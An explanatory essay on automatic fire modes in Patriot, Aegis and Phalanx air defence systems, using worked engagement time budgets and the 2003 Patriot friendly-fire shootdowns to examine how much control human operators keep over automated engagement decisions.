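# Automatic Engagement Modes in Ship and Missile Air Defence and the 2003 Patriot Fratricides

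## Why air defence has only seconds to decide

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) named the dead as the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, and the Navy pilot, Nathan White.

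Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew runs the fight. The US Army has had Patriot since the early 1980s, at first for defence against aircraft and, since the 1991 Gulf War, mostly against ballistic missiles. US Patriot units fought 11 engagements in the 2003 war, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by an engineering psychologist who investigated the friendly-fire losses for the Army Research Laboratory. Nine of the engagements destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were fratricides, or killings of one's own side, in which the system had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

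In semi-automatic mode, Patriot proposes an engagement and fires only if an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires at a track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The US Navy also has automatic settings in Aegis, the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers, and in Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. The argument for automatic modes is that some attacks leave a person too little time to give an order. The time available depends on the attacker's speed and path, and on how much work has to happen before an interceptor can leave its launcher.

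### From first echo to interception

Air defence follows much the same sequence on land and at sea. *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's field manual for air and missile defence, lists six tasks for sensors: detect, acquire, track, classify, discriminate and identify.

Air defences usually detect a target by its radar echo, though a passive receiver can give the first warning. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a US Navy training text, describes an imaginary attack on a cruiser in which the first alarm comes from equipment that picks up the attacking aircraft's own radar. The ship's long-range search radar finds a faint echo moments later. A single echo gives only the object's position, so the radar has to measure repeatedly before the computer can form a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and course. The computer needs a track to predict where the object will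 be.

The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the object is an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Discrimination means picking out the dangerous object from whatever flies alongside it, such as a spent booster or debris. Identification is the separate task of determining whose object it is. For aircraft, the main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, explains that a station on the ground or in the air sends a signal and the aircraft replies. IFF has five modes, which can work alone or in parallel. All Coalition aircraft over Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted; Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence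 that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder doesn't reply either.

Then a person or a machine has to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement are the orders that set when and at what a unit may fire. In a Patriot control station, a tactical control officer identifies the target and makes the decision, while a tactical control assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), MIT coursework that drew on open sources.

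For the launch, the computer predicts the intercept point, where interceptor and target should meet, and the interceptor heads there. Sensors track both, and the interceptor receives steering commands on the way. Many interceptors explode close to the target and rely on fragments to destroy it. Patriot's newer PAC-3 missile turns on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys the target by hitting it. The crew or the computer then assesses whether the target is falling and, if it is not, whether there is time for another shot.

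### The threats, and the time each one leaves

Aircraft generally leave the most time to decide, because at medium or high altitude they appear on radar far away and need many minutes to arrive. In the Navy's scenario, the officer on watch uses those minutes to find out who the pilot is and what the pilot intends. He can tell the captain, alert the other ships, and wait until the approaching aircraft's radar changes from a search pattern to tracking a single target, which he takes as a sign that a missile launch is imminent. He declares hostile intent and chooses a weapon only after that. Once the aircraft releases a missile, he has much less time to respond.

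A cruise missile flies under power all the way to its target, like a small pilotless aircraft. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) sorts cruise missiles by altitude into high, low and surface-skimming. Flying high saves fuel but makes a missile easier to detect. A low missile stays below the defender's line of sight for most of its journey, and one that skims the surface, usually the sea, stays below it longest. Low flight also makes missiles harder to track. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that radars can have difficulty following cruise missiles and that crews can confuse them with aircraft. Patriot units shot down none of the Iraqi cruise missiles in 2003.

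Anti-radiation missiles home on radar emissions, so a crew that fires at one is defending its own battery. Losing the radar would also end the battery's protection of everyone it covers, so the crew has good reason to shoot early. The crew who fired on the Tornado saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them on their screen, and the British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide.

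A tactical ballistic missile burns its motor early in flight, climbs, and falls on its target at several times the speed of sound. Its arc is regular enough for a computer to predict where it will land, and friendly aircraft have no reason to fly such a path. Identification should therefore be easy if the track is real, but the missile's speed leaves little time to decide.

### A worked time budget

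The time budget is the number of seconds between when a threat is first detected and the last moment an interceptor can still stop it. A sea-skimming missile is the clearest example because the curve of the Earth determines when a ship can first detect it. The figures below are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular ship or missile.

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, with a slight bend toward the ground. Engineers allow for the bend by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, the method that RF Essentials, an engineering reference, sets out. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the radar horizon then works out at

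d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ that of the target. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the roots are 4.47 and 2.24, and d is about 27.6 km. Until the missile is that close, the radar cannot detect it, however powerful the transmitter. (An aircraft at 10,000 m clears the same radar's horizon at about 430 km.)

Suppose that the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s and must meet the missile no nearer than 5 km from the ship. The missile has 22.6 km to fly between the horizon and the meeting point. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. So the last useful launch comes at

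t = (d − r) / v − r / u

after the missile crosses the horizon, with r for the distance of the meeting point, v for the missile's speed and u for the interceptor's. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the answer is about 70 seconds. At 900 m/s it is about 20.

Not all of that time is available for deciding, because the radar needs several measurements to form a track and the launcher needs its data. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) gives a hypothetical surface-to-air system a reaction time of 8 seconds. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses 10 seconds in an example, during which a missile at the speed of sound covers 3.43 km. Subtracting 8 seconds leaves about 62 against the slower missile and 12 against the faster one.

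If the defender wants to see whether the first interceptor worked before firing a second, a tactic known as shoot-look-shoot, the first interception has to happen earlier and farther out. If the look takes 5 seconds and the second interceptor flies for another 5, the first must reach the incoming missile 10 seconds before it would get to the 5 km point. At that moment the slower missile is 8 km away and the faster one 14 km, so the first interceptor has to fly for 8 and 14 seconds respectively.

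| Seconds after the missile crosses the horizon (rounded) | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the 5 km meeting point | 75 | 25 |
| Last launch for a single shot | 70 | 20 |
| Time left for deciding, after 8 s of reaction time | 62 | 12 |
| Last launch of the first shot, if a look and a second shot are to follow | 57 | 1 |
| Time left for deciding, after 8 s of reaction time | 49 | none |

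Against the faster missile, the defender cannot shoot, look and shoot again, because the first interceptor would have to launch before the system had finished building its track. Atkinson and Kress make the same distinction more generally in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, where a short-range threat may allow only one engagement and a long-range threat several. The defender can instead fire two or more interceptors together, but this uses more ammunition and gives up the chance to see the result of the first before launching the others.

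The example favours the defender by assuming that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, which clutter from waves or a nearby coast may prevent. However, it leaves out the earlier warning that a second ship or an aircraft overhead could send. Raising the radar from 20 m to 30 m moves the horizon out to 31.8 km, which adds some 14 seconds against the slower missile and fewer than 5 against the faster. Engineers have generally tried to gain time by making the defence react faster. Ousborne, writing on ship defence for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, called more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control "essential to shorten reaction time".

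The frigate USS Stark faced missiles of the slower kind in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, when an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Station HYPO, a naval history site, gives the launch range of the first as 22.5 nautical miles, about 42 km, and the time to impact as two minutes. The forward lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant surface contact. A minute later the ship was hailing the Mirage by radio, and the tactical action officer had Phalanx put on standby. The lookout then reported an inbound missile, but the report never reached that officer, and the Exocet struck seconds later. Two minutes was in theory enough time for a defence, but the crew spent it working out that they were under attack.

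### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile flies for several minutes, but a battery near the target can use only part of that time. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein, the Iraqi missile of the 1991 war, and three to four for the shorter-range Al Samoud of 2003. Early in its flight the missile is climbing, far beyond any Patriot interceptor's reach, and an interceptor can meet it only near the end of its fall.

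The same study gives times for the steps on the ground: 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify it, check the expected impact point and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load the interceptor's data. The interceptor therefore launches after 50 to 100 seconds. That is fast enough against an Al Samoud, though the slowest case leaves little time to spare once the interceptor's flight is counted. It may be too slow against the FROG-7, a short-range rocket that Iraq also fired in 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the Army's report on the war, crews had to detect and engage a FROG-7 within roughly 90 seconds.

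The times in more recent accounts fall in the same range or below it. When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the Patriot crews there could expect about two minutes "to either succeed or fail", according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (Altman, 2025) reports a retired Army colonel's estimate that the crews fired two to four interceptors at each incoming missile, as one would expect if they had no time to check the result of one shot before firing the next.

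The figure is even smaller at sea. In *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), the destroyer's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, says his crew had nine to 20 seconds from start to finish to respond to missiles that Houthi forces fired from Yemen. In that time they had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. Robertson and Caine may have started their clocks at different points, so the difference between their figures is weak evidence of which crew had the harder task.

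### Where the person stands

A person can have one of three roles in an engagement. In the first, usually called "in the loop", the system fires only when a human operator orders each shot. "On the loop" means that the system carries out the engagement by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, which engineers call supervisory control. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene once the system is running. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, treats the three as stages. It recommends keeping a person in the loop during testing, training and early fielding, and describes on-the-loop control as a possible precautionary step toward higher autonomy.

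Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Bertuccelli calls these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. The crew have the same few seconds to judge a track in either mode. If they run out of time, hesitate or are looking at something else, the threat gets through in semi-automatic mode, whereas the system fires in automatic mode. An operator on the loop may get a little more time because the crew can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In the worked example, that would add 5 seconds.

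Hawley, who is sceptical of automatic fire, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for an operator to control each one directly. Time is also short at sea. In the worked example, the faster missile leaves a ship's officer 12 seconds and the slower one leaves 62. If the officer needed the 10 to 60 seconds that Bertuccelli allows a Patriot officer for verification, the quickest check would just fit in the first case, and the slowest would take nearly all the time in the second.

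With an aircraft at medium altitude, a crew has minutes to decide, and the hard part is identifying whose it is. A Patriot crew may face both this problem and the need to decide within seconds in the same hour. The crew that shot down the Tornado was watching for ballistic missiles when the aircraft's track appeared.

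## Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes

During an air battle, the only staffed station in a Patriot battery is the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual, describes the equipment and follows an engagement from the first search to the result. The Army wrote it before Patriot could engage ballistic missiles and has upgraded the system several times since, so current software will differ in places from the manual's description.

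### The battery and its crew

Three soldiers work in the station. The tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant each sit at a radar console, and the third runs the radios. One console is used to start and monitor engagements, while the operator at the other makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft. A computer in the same shelter directs the radar, the launchers and the missiles in flight.

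The radar antenna stays still and steers its beam electronically. The radar searches, tracks, sends IFF queries and guides interceptors with nobody on board. Because it faces one direction, a battery defends a sector rather than the whole sky. Up to eight launchers, each with four missiles, stand between 120 metres and a kilometre from the radar. After setting up a launcher, the crew turn a switch that passes control to the station, then have one minute to get at least 90 metres away.

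A battalion normally has six batteries and can have 192 missiles ready to fire. A tactical director and an assistant work in the battalion's own shelter, the information and coordination central, which has consoles much like those in the batteries but no radar. Their computer compares the batteries' reports so that an aircraft followed by three batteries appears as one track. The director and assistant settle disagreements about a track's identity and can order a battery to fire. An Army brigade and the Air Force are above the battalion, and the Air Force, as Hawley explains, has operational control of Patriot units.

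### From search to the queue

The two modes work in the same way until the decision to fire. Once the computer has given a track an identity, which an operator can change, it checks whether the rules allow automatic fire at that track. Commanders set these rules through a weapons control status, either for a battery's whole area or for particular blocks of airspace:

- Under "weapons hold", the computer fires at nothing by itself, though the crew can still fire at hostile tracks by hand.
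- Under "weapons tight", it may fire automatically at hostile tracks.
- Under "weapons free", it may also fire automatically at unknown tracks.

The computer next determines whether the track threatens anything. Crews enter the places the battery is defending and rank them from 1 to 8. For each track, the computer then calculates what the U.S. Army calls the "time to last launch". This is the same quantity as the last useful launch in the ship example, with the edge of the defended place as the meeting point. A negative number means the target could reach that edge before an interceptor does.

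Tracks that pass these tests join the "to-be-engaged queue". Tracks that threaten the most important places come first, and among those that threaten places of equal rank, any with less than ten seconds left move ahead of the others. The computer recalculates the queue every second, but the order on the battery's screen changes only when the assistant presses a switch. A blinking track number means the displayed order is out of date.

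### Who gives the order

In semi-automatic mode, the screen counts down to when a shot has a good chance of hitting. The assistant should press the engage switch when the countdown reaches zero, and must press it before the time to last launch runs out. If the assistant does nothing, the battery does not fire. The battalion may also order the engagement, in which case an alert appears on the assistant's console and the assistant presses the switch.

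In automatic mode, the same countdown shows the seconds until the computer fires without any action by the crew. The crew can still fire at other tracks manually. If the computer cannot immediately engage the track at the top of the queue, it may move on to the next.

The crew's chance to object depends partly on the operator override time, which can be set from 0 to 30 seconds. A track has to stay on the queue for at least that long before the computer may fire at it. A dash in front of the countdown means that the computer is ready to fire and is waiting only for that time to run out. With the setting at zero, the crew have no guaranteed time to look at the track. A 30-second setting, however, would have been too long for the faster missile in the worked example, which left an officer 12 seconds to fire.

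The steps after the decision are again the same in both modes. The computer chooses a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the missile and sends a final IFF query. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, cancels the engagement and changes the track's identity to "true friend". A valid reply in Mode 1 or Mode 3A puts the engagement on hold. If the IFF equipment is unavailable, the computer skips this check and continues the engagement.

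After the missile should have met its target, the computer checks for signs of a kill. If the result is still unclear after a set delay, it assumes the target survived and considers it for engagement again. In automatic mode, this could lead to a second launch without an operator's order.

### Where an operator can stop it

The operator can override any automatic engagement decision, according to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. Some overrides stop much more than others. Those in the table come from the 1987 manual, except for aborting a single interceptor in flight, which Hawley describes.

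| What the operator does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Marks the track as a friend | The track is no longer eligible for engagement |
| Resets the track to unknown | The computer works out its identity again |
| Switches the area to weapons hold | The computer fires at nothing by itself there |
| Puts a hold on one track | The last check before launch blocks the engagement |
| Drops the track | The radar will probably find the object again and start a new track |
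| Aborts an interceptor in flight | The engagement ends without a hit |
| Turns off the radar | The battery loses every missile in flight and every track |

Turning off the radar also leaves the battery unable to detect a real attack. The other actions are more precise, but an operator has no reason to take them without first suspecting that something is wrong with the track.

### Automatic fire for ballistic missiles only

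In the 1987 manual, crews choose one mode for all targets. By 2003 they could choose by type of target. Hawley describes the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown as in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies that a battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles while its crew kept the decision on aircraft. The split reflects how much time each kind of target leaves the crew to decide, but if the computer misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the automatic setting applies to it.

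According to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, a battery's radar detects aircraft at shorter range when it is searching for ballistic missiles. A crew using this setting may therefore have less time than usual to identify an aircraft. Under the manual, a unit assigned only to ballistic missile defence may engage aircraft only on orders from higher authority, and only if doing so does not distract from that task.

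A crew can also hold back automatic fire by changing the status of its launchers. A launcher on "ready" can fire as soon as the computer selects it, but one on "standby" cannot. If every launcher in a battery is on standby, the system can stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and ranking targets without launching anything. Commanders adopted this arrangement in 2003, after the loss of the Tornado, apparently because they wanted, in Hawley's words, "a 'second look'" before the system could engage.

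In semi-automatic mode, a launcher moved from standby back to ready waits for an order to fire. In automatic mode, if an eligible track is already waiting, the first available launcher fires at it. Someone who asks for a ready launcher may only want to be prepared, but the effect is the same as approving the shot. The F/A-18 was lost under this arrangement. Keeping launchers on standby in automatic mode can therefore look like semi-automatic mode, but it lacks the main safeguard, which is that an operator has to choose the particular track.

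### A mode inherited from Safeguard

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. He describes semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, an earlier Army air defence missile system, and automatic mode as a break with everything before it. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told him that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard.

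The United States briefly deployed Safeguard, its first operational defence against ballistic missiles, in the 1970s. Once its operators had given permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, when the country would have tolerated very high risks. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and the radar picture more ambiguous, so the chance of mistaking one object for another is much greater.

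The evidence that Patriot inherited Safeguard's logic is one engineer's remark, which Hawley published decades later. Hawley's criticism doesn't depend on that remark, because a mode that leaves operators little influence would work badly in crowded airspace wherever its logic came from.

Hawley's account of how the Army came to use the automatic mode is harder to reconcile with the documents. He recalls that some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode from the start, that his team's early work supported the case against using it on conventional air threats, and that the first tactical guidance told units not to use it. He says the contractor included it anyway because it was available and because some Cold War situations might call for it. Yet in February 1987 the U.S. Army's manual called automatic the "preferred engagement mode" for Patriot, citing the expected intensity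 of future conflicts. The guidance may have changed between 1984 and 1987, or Hawley's memory of it may be imperfect. Either way, four years before the Gulf War the Army had stated in writing that it preferred automatic fire against aircraft, the use that worried Hawley and his colleagues.

### The 1991 war

Upgrades that began in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used the system in automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Patriot reportedly came close to firing on friendly aircraft because of classification or identification errors, but Hawley calls these reports anecdotal, and no shootdown followed.

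The Army came home very confident in Patriot. Hawley thinks this confidence turned into complacency and then into overreliance on automatic mode. He declines to judge how many Scuds Patriot stopped, and others doubted that the number was high. Bertuccelli quotes MIT professor Theodore Postol as putting the intercept rate at "possibly even 0%". If Postol was right, the war showed that Patriot could fire at ballistic missiles in time, but not that it could hit them.

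In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper for the Army's air defence centre on the problems of automating command and control. He urged developers to be careful with automatic mode but did not persuade them. His 2007 review describes Patriot moving "by degrees" from manual to supervisory control over 25 years as the Army added more automation.

In the best-known Patriot failure of 1991, the system did not engage a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place and the battery did not track it. Semi-automatic mode would not have helped, because the crew would have had no track to engage.

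### "Mostly an all-or-none operating mode"

Hawley's main criticism of Patriot is that its automatic feature is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". He means that operators can let the computer run the engagement or stop it, but have few "decision leverage points", his term for opportunities to influence how it chooses and engages targets during a fight. This matters because he also considers the computer's rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. A person's judgement would be most useful in those situations, but the mode lets that person do little except veto the shot.

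Under the 1987 manual, the crew have more control than this suggests. They can change the weapons control status, the override time and the list of defended places during a battle. But these settings apply to many tracks at once, so they are of little use to an operator who is worried about one. For a single track, the operator can apply a hold, change the identity or drop the track. Resetting the identity to unknown comes closest to what Hawley wants, because it makes the computer evaluate the track again. In a weapons-tight area, it also stops automatic fire for as long as the track remains unknown.

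The 1987 controls let an operator correct the computer about whether a track is friendly or hostile, however, they offer no obvious way to correct it about what kind of object the track is. Patriot's errors in 2003 were about the kind of object, or about whether there was an object at all. Hawley's criticism is therefore stronger for the Patriot of 2003, which also engaged ballistic missiles, than for the system in the 1987 manual.

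The manual also describes a method that falls between the two modes. An operator at the battalion selects a track for the computer to engage, and the computer chooses the battery and fires when the chance of success is high. The battalion used this mainly for targets that the brigade had assigned and that were still outside Patriot's best range. Patriot's designers could therefore separate choosing a target from engaging it, at least when there was time to choose.

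### The case for automatic mode

Patriot has an automatic mode partly for speed and partly to handle large numbers of targets. In 1987 the Army expected large formations of enemy aircraft, and each battery had two people at consoles to deal with them. In semi-automatic mode, the assistant has to press a switch for each target in a queue that may change every second, while the officer tries to make sure that none of the targets is friendly.

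Ballistic missiles make this harder. If six Al Samouds arrive together and the officer checks them one at a time, at Bertuccelli's 10 to 60 seconds each, the checks take one to six minutes, while the missiles' whole flight lasts three or four. A crew under attack would probably take shortcuts, such as treating the whole group as hostile after checking one missile. The operator would then be approving most of the shots without examining the targets, which removes much of the benefit of semi-automatic mode.

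Hawley accepts this argument. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many missiles that the operators cannot keep up. He also warns that operators may make the opposite mistake from the one he saw in 2003 and "under-trust the automation", interfering so much that the system cannot respond in time. He objects that the Army adopted Safeguard's mode without enough thought about how Patriot's work differed.

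The crew can give their full attention to a single track on an otherwise quiet screen, so the number of targets doesn't justify automatic fire. The only remaining reason to let the computer fire is that the crew have too little time to examine the track.

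## Aegis, Phalanx and automatic fire at sea

A Patriot crew can limit automatic fire to certain areas and to tracks with certain identities. Officers on a US Navy Aegis ship can write the conditions for automatic fire themselves, for example so that the computer fires without an order only at a fast, low object that is already close. Phalanx, the gun that protects the same ships when their missiles have failed, works by much simpler rules and has hit a friendly ship and an allied aircraft.

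### Radar, computers and crew

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers and weapons into one system. The US Navy first fielded it in 1983, and in *Army of None* (2018) the defence analyst Paul Scharre counted more than eighty US warships with it. Like Patriot's radar, the Aegis SPY radar steers its beam electronically, but its antennas face in every direction. It can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. The Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* gives its capacity as more than 100 targets. A computer called Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into a single track file, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. The main weapon against aircraft and missiles is the Standard Missile.

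The crew fights from the combat information centre, a room of consoles inside the ship. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulation of this room on an Aegis cruiser. Naval Postgraduate School researchers built it from interviews with five air-defence experts. The simulated team has eleven positions, some of which serve a whole group of ships. For the cruiser itself, a tactical action officer leads the team, and another officer manages detection and identification. An identification supervisor sends IFF queries and issues radio warnings. The missile systems supervisor fires the missiles and the Phalanx gun, but only under orders.

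A shot ordered by hand therefore involves several people, each of whom takes time and may notice a mistake. In the simulation, a cautious officer may take up to 30 seconds to decide and an aggressive one up to 10. The experts estimated these figures from experience rather than measuring them.

### From manual to Auto-Special

Aegis has four engagement settings. Scharre learned about them from Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. In the table, a "firing solution" is the data an interceptor needs to reach its target.

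| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Directs the engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still act before a missile launches |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets its conditions | Can stop the engagement |

Despite its name, "Auto SM" (SM stands for Standard Missile) is a semi-automatic mode, because nothing launches until a person acts. Only Auto-Special is automatic. Ozkan and colleagues also describe Auto-Special as a rule for a fast anti-ship missile detected very close to the ship, and say it is meant to reduce reaction time and human error. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, uses only the general terms manual, semiautomatic and automatic.

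Galluch's sailors demonstrated the settings to Scharre in a simulator. In manual, they targeted a track and launched in under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before the missiles launched.

A manual shot at that speed would just fit into the 62 seconds an officer had against the slower sea-skimming missile in the worked example. Semi-Auto might be too slow for the faster missile, which left the officer 12 seconds. The demonstration also made the manual shot look easier than it would be in a fight, because the sailors dealt with one track at a time and nobody had to identify it.

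### An example of a doctrine statement

Crews use doctrine statements to tell Aegis which setting applies to which tracks. Scharre, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons*, compared this to programming the system with instructions for particular conditions. One statement can put aircraft under Auto SM, and another can put cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special.

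The Navy has good reason to keep its real statements secret, since an enemy who knew the conditions could plan an attack that avoided them. The following statement is invented, and its numbers describe no real ship:

*If a track is hostile, and is closing at more than 250 m/s, and is below 100 m, and is within 10 km, and lies on a bearing between 030° and 120°, engage it under Auto-Special.*

The bearings cover the side of the ship facing the enemy's coast. A track has to meet every condition, as these three examples show.

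| Track | Identity | Speed | Altitude | Range | Bearing | Does Aegis fire by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | Hostile | 300 m/s | 5 m | 9 km | 060° | Yes |
| Airliner | Neutral | 230 m/s | 10,000 m | 40 km | 060° | No, only the bearing matches |
| Friendly fighter with a failed transponder | Unknown | 270 m/s | 80 m | 9 km | 060° | No, but only because of its identity |

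The airliner is safe even if the crew wrongly marks it as hostile, because it is too high, too slow and too far away. Only the identity condition protects the friendly fighter. If the captain extends the statement to unknown tracks, Aegis will fire at the fighter. If he limits it to hostile ones, an anti-ship missile could get through before anyone marks it as hostile. A rule like this one limits the number of aircraft that a wrong identification can endanger, but it doesn't remove the problem of identification.

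The range condition determines how much time the crew has to fire before Aegis does. In the worked example, the slower missile comes within 10 km about 59 seconds after it crosses the horizon, and the faster one after about 20. After 8 seconds of reaction time, the crew has about 51 seconds to fire by hand in the slower case and 12 in the faster. If they have not fired by then, Aegis does, and the interceptor meets the slower missile about 7.7 km from the ship and the faster one about 5.3 km away, both outside the example's 5 km limit.

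Patriot's operator override time also lets the crew act first, but it is a fixed number of seconds. A range condition gives the crew more time against a slower missile without changing the setting.

### Who writes the rules and who can fire

Each ship has a doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. Galluch said the board starts writing statements months before a deployment, using what it knows about the region, the mission and the likely threats. The captain approves them. The crew can store them singly or in packages and bring them up within seconds.

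There are two broad kinds of doctrine package. Non-saturation doctrine is for times when the crew can examine each threat carefully. Saturation doctrine is for attacks with more missiles than the crew can handle, and one button can activate the whole package. Galluch justified automatic fire mainly by the number of threats. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles, but a watch of ten or twelve people might be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats while cruise missiles came in from several directions.

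Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though he can delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. The ship's weapons cannot fire until an officer turns a key in the fire inhibit switch to the right, which changes a light from red to green. Until then, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever command the computer sends.

The switch lets the crew test doctrine safely where they will use it. When they arrive in a theatre, they activate the statements with the weapons disabled and see whether anything in the area would have caused the ship to fire. A simulator ashore might not include the airliners, helicopters and radar echoes that the ship meets.

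In Scharre's demonstration, the key stayed on red after the sailors activated Auto-Special. When Galluch ordered the key turned to green, the computer fired at the track, and the officer then immediately turned the key back to red. In another run, the sailors aborted the missile in flight.

With Auto-Special active, the key works much like the standby setting on Patriot's launchers in 2003, but Galluch's team understood that turning it to green meant firing. If many missiles were coming in, a captain would probably have to leave the key on green. Aegis would then work much like Patriot in automatic mode, though with better-chosen conditions for firing.

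### How much the conditions help

Scharre argues that an Aegis captain uses automation to carry out his own intentions, while Patriot's automation in 2003 carried out those of the designers and testers who had written its rules years earlier. He also notes that Galluch had eighteen years of experience when he took command of a destroyer, while the person who made the decision in the first Patriot fratricide was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

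This contrast is somewhat overstated, since Patriot crews could also adjust some settings. But they could not make the computer ignore everything above a certain height or beyond a certain distance.

Aegis applies the conditions in a doctrine statement to the track, which may be wrong. If the radar reports the wrong speed or altitude, or someone assigns the wrong identity, a friendly aircraft can meet every condition of a carefully written statement. A statement that exempts friendly tracks does not protect an aircraft the ship has failed to identify as friendly. Identification was a weakness in the Red Sea. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 there in December 2024, on its captain's decision, the Navy found a fault in how IFF worked with other equipment. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a senior officer said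 the problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected other ships.

Scharre gives the Aegis safety record as evidence that crews can use a complex weapon with few accidents. He wrote that there had been no similar incident in the nearly thirty years since the crew of USS Vincennes chose to fire on an airliner in 1988. But Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no doctrine active, and that captains would normally activate it only if they expected a fight. If other captains did the same, the record mostly comes from ships whose crews fired by hand or didn't fire at all. It shows that crews handled the option of automatic fire responsibly, but it provides little evidence about how Auto-Special performs around friendly aircraft.

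### Phalanx

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with six rotating barrels, mounted with its own radars and computer. Navies also put it on ships without Aegis. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, gives its rate of fire as up to 4,500 rounds a minute.

Phalanx uses one radar to search for objects, and its computer works out whether each one is closing, how fast it is moving and whether its path could reach the ship. A second radar follows the target, and the gun opens fire when the target comes within range. While the gun fires, the system tracks both the target and its own bullets and corrects the aim to bring them together. The gun stops firing when the target no longer appears to be a threat, and the search continues. Once the crew has enabled automatic fire, all this happens without a further order, though the crew can still stop the gun. Phalanx does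 not check IFF, so it does not distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

The gun's range is very short, and Ozkan and colleagues use one nautical mile (1.85 km) in their simulation. A missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in about 6 seconds, during which the gun could fire about 460 rounds. At 900 m/s, the missile takes about 2 seconds. Nobody could identify a target and order each burst in that time, so automatic fire is the normal way to use the weapon against missiles.

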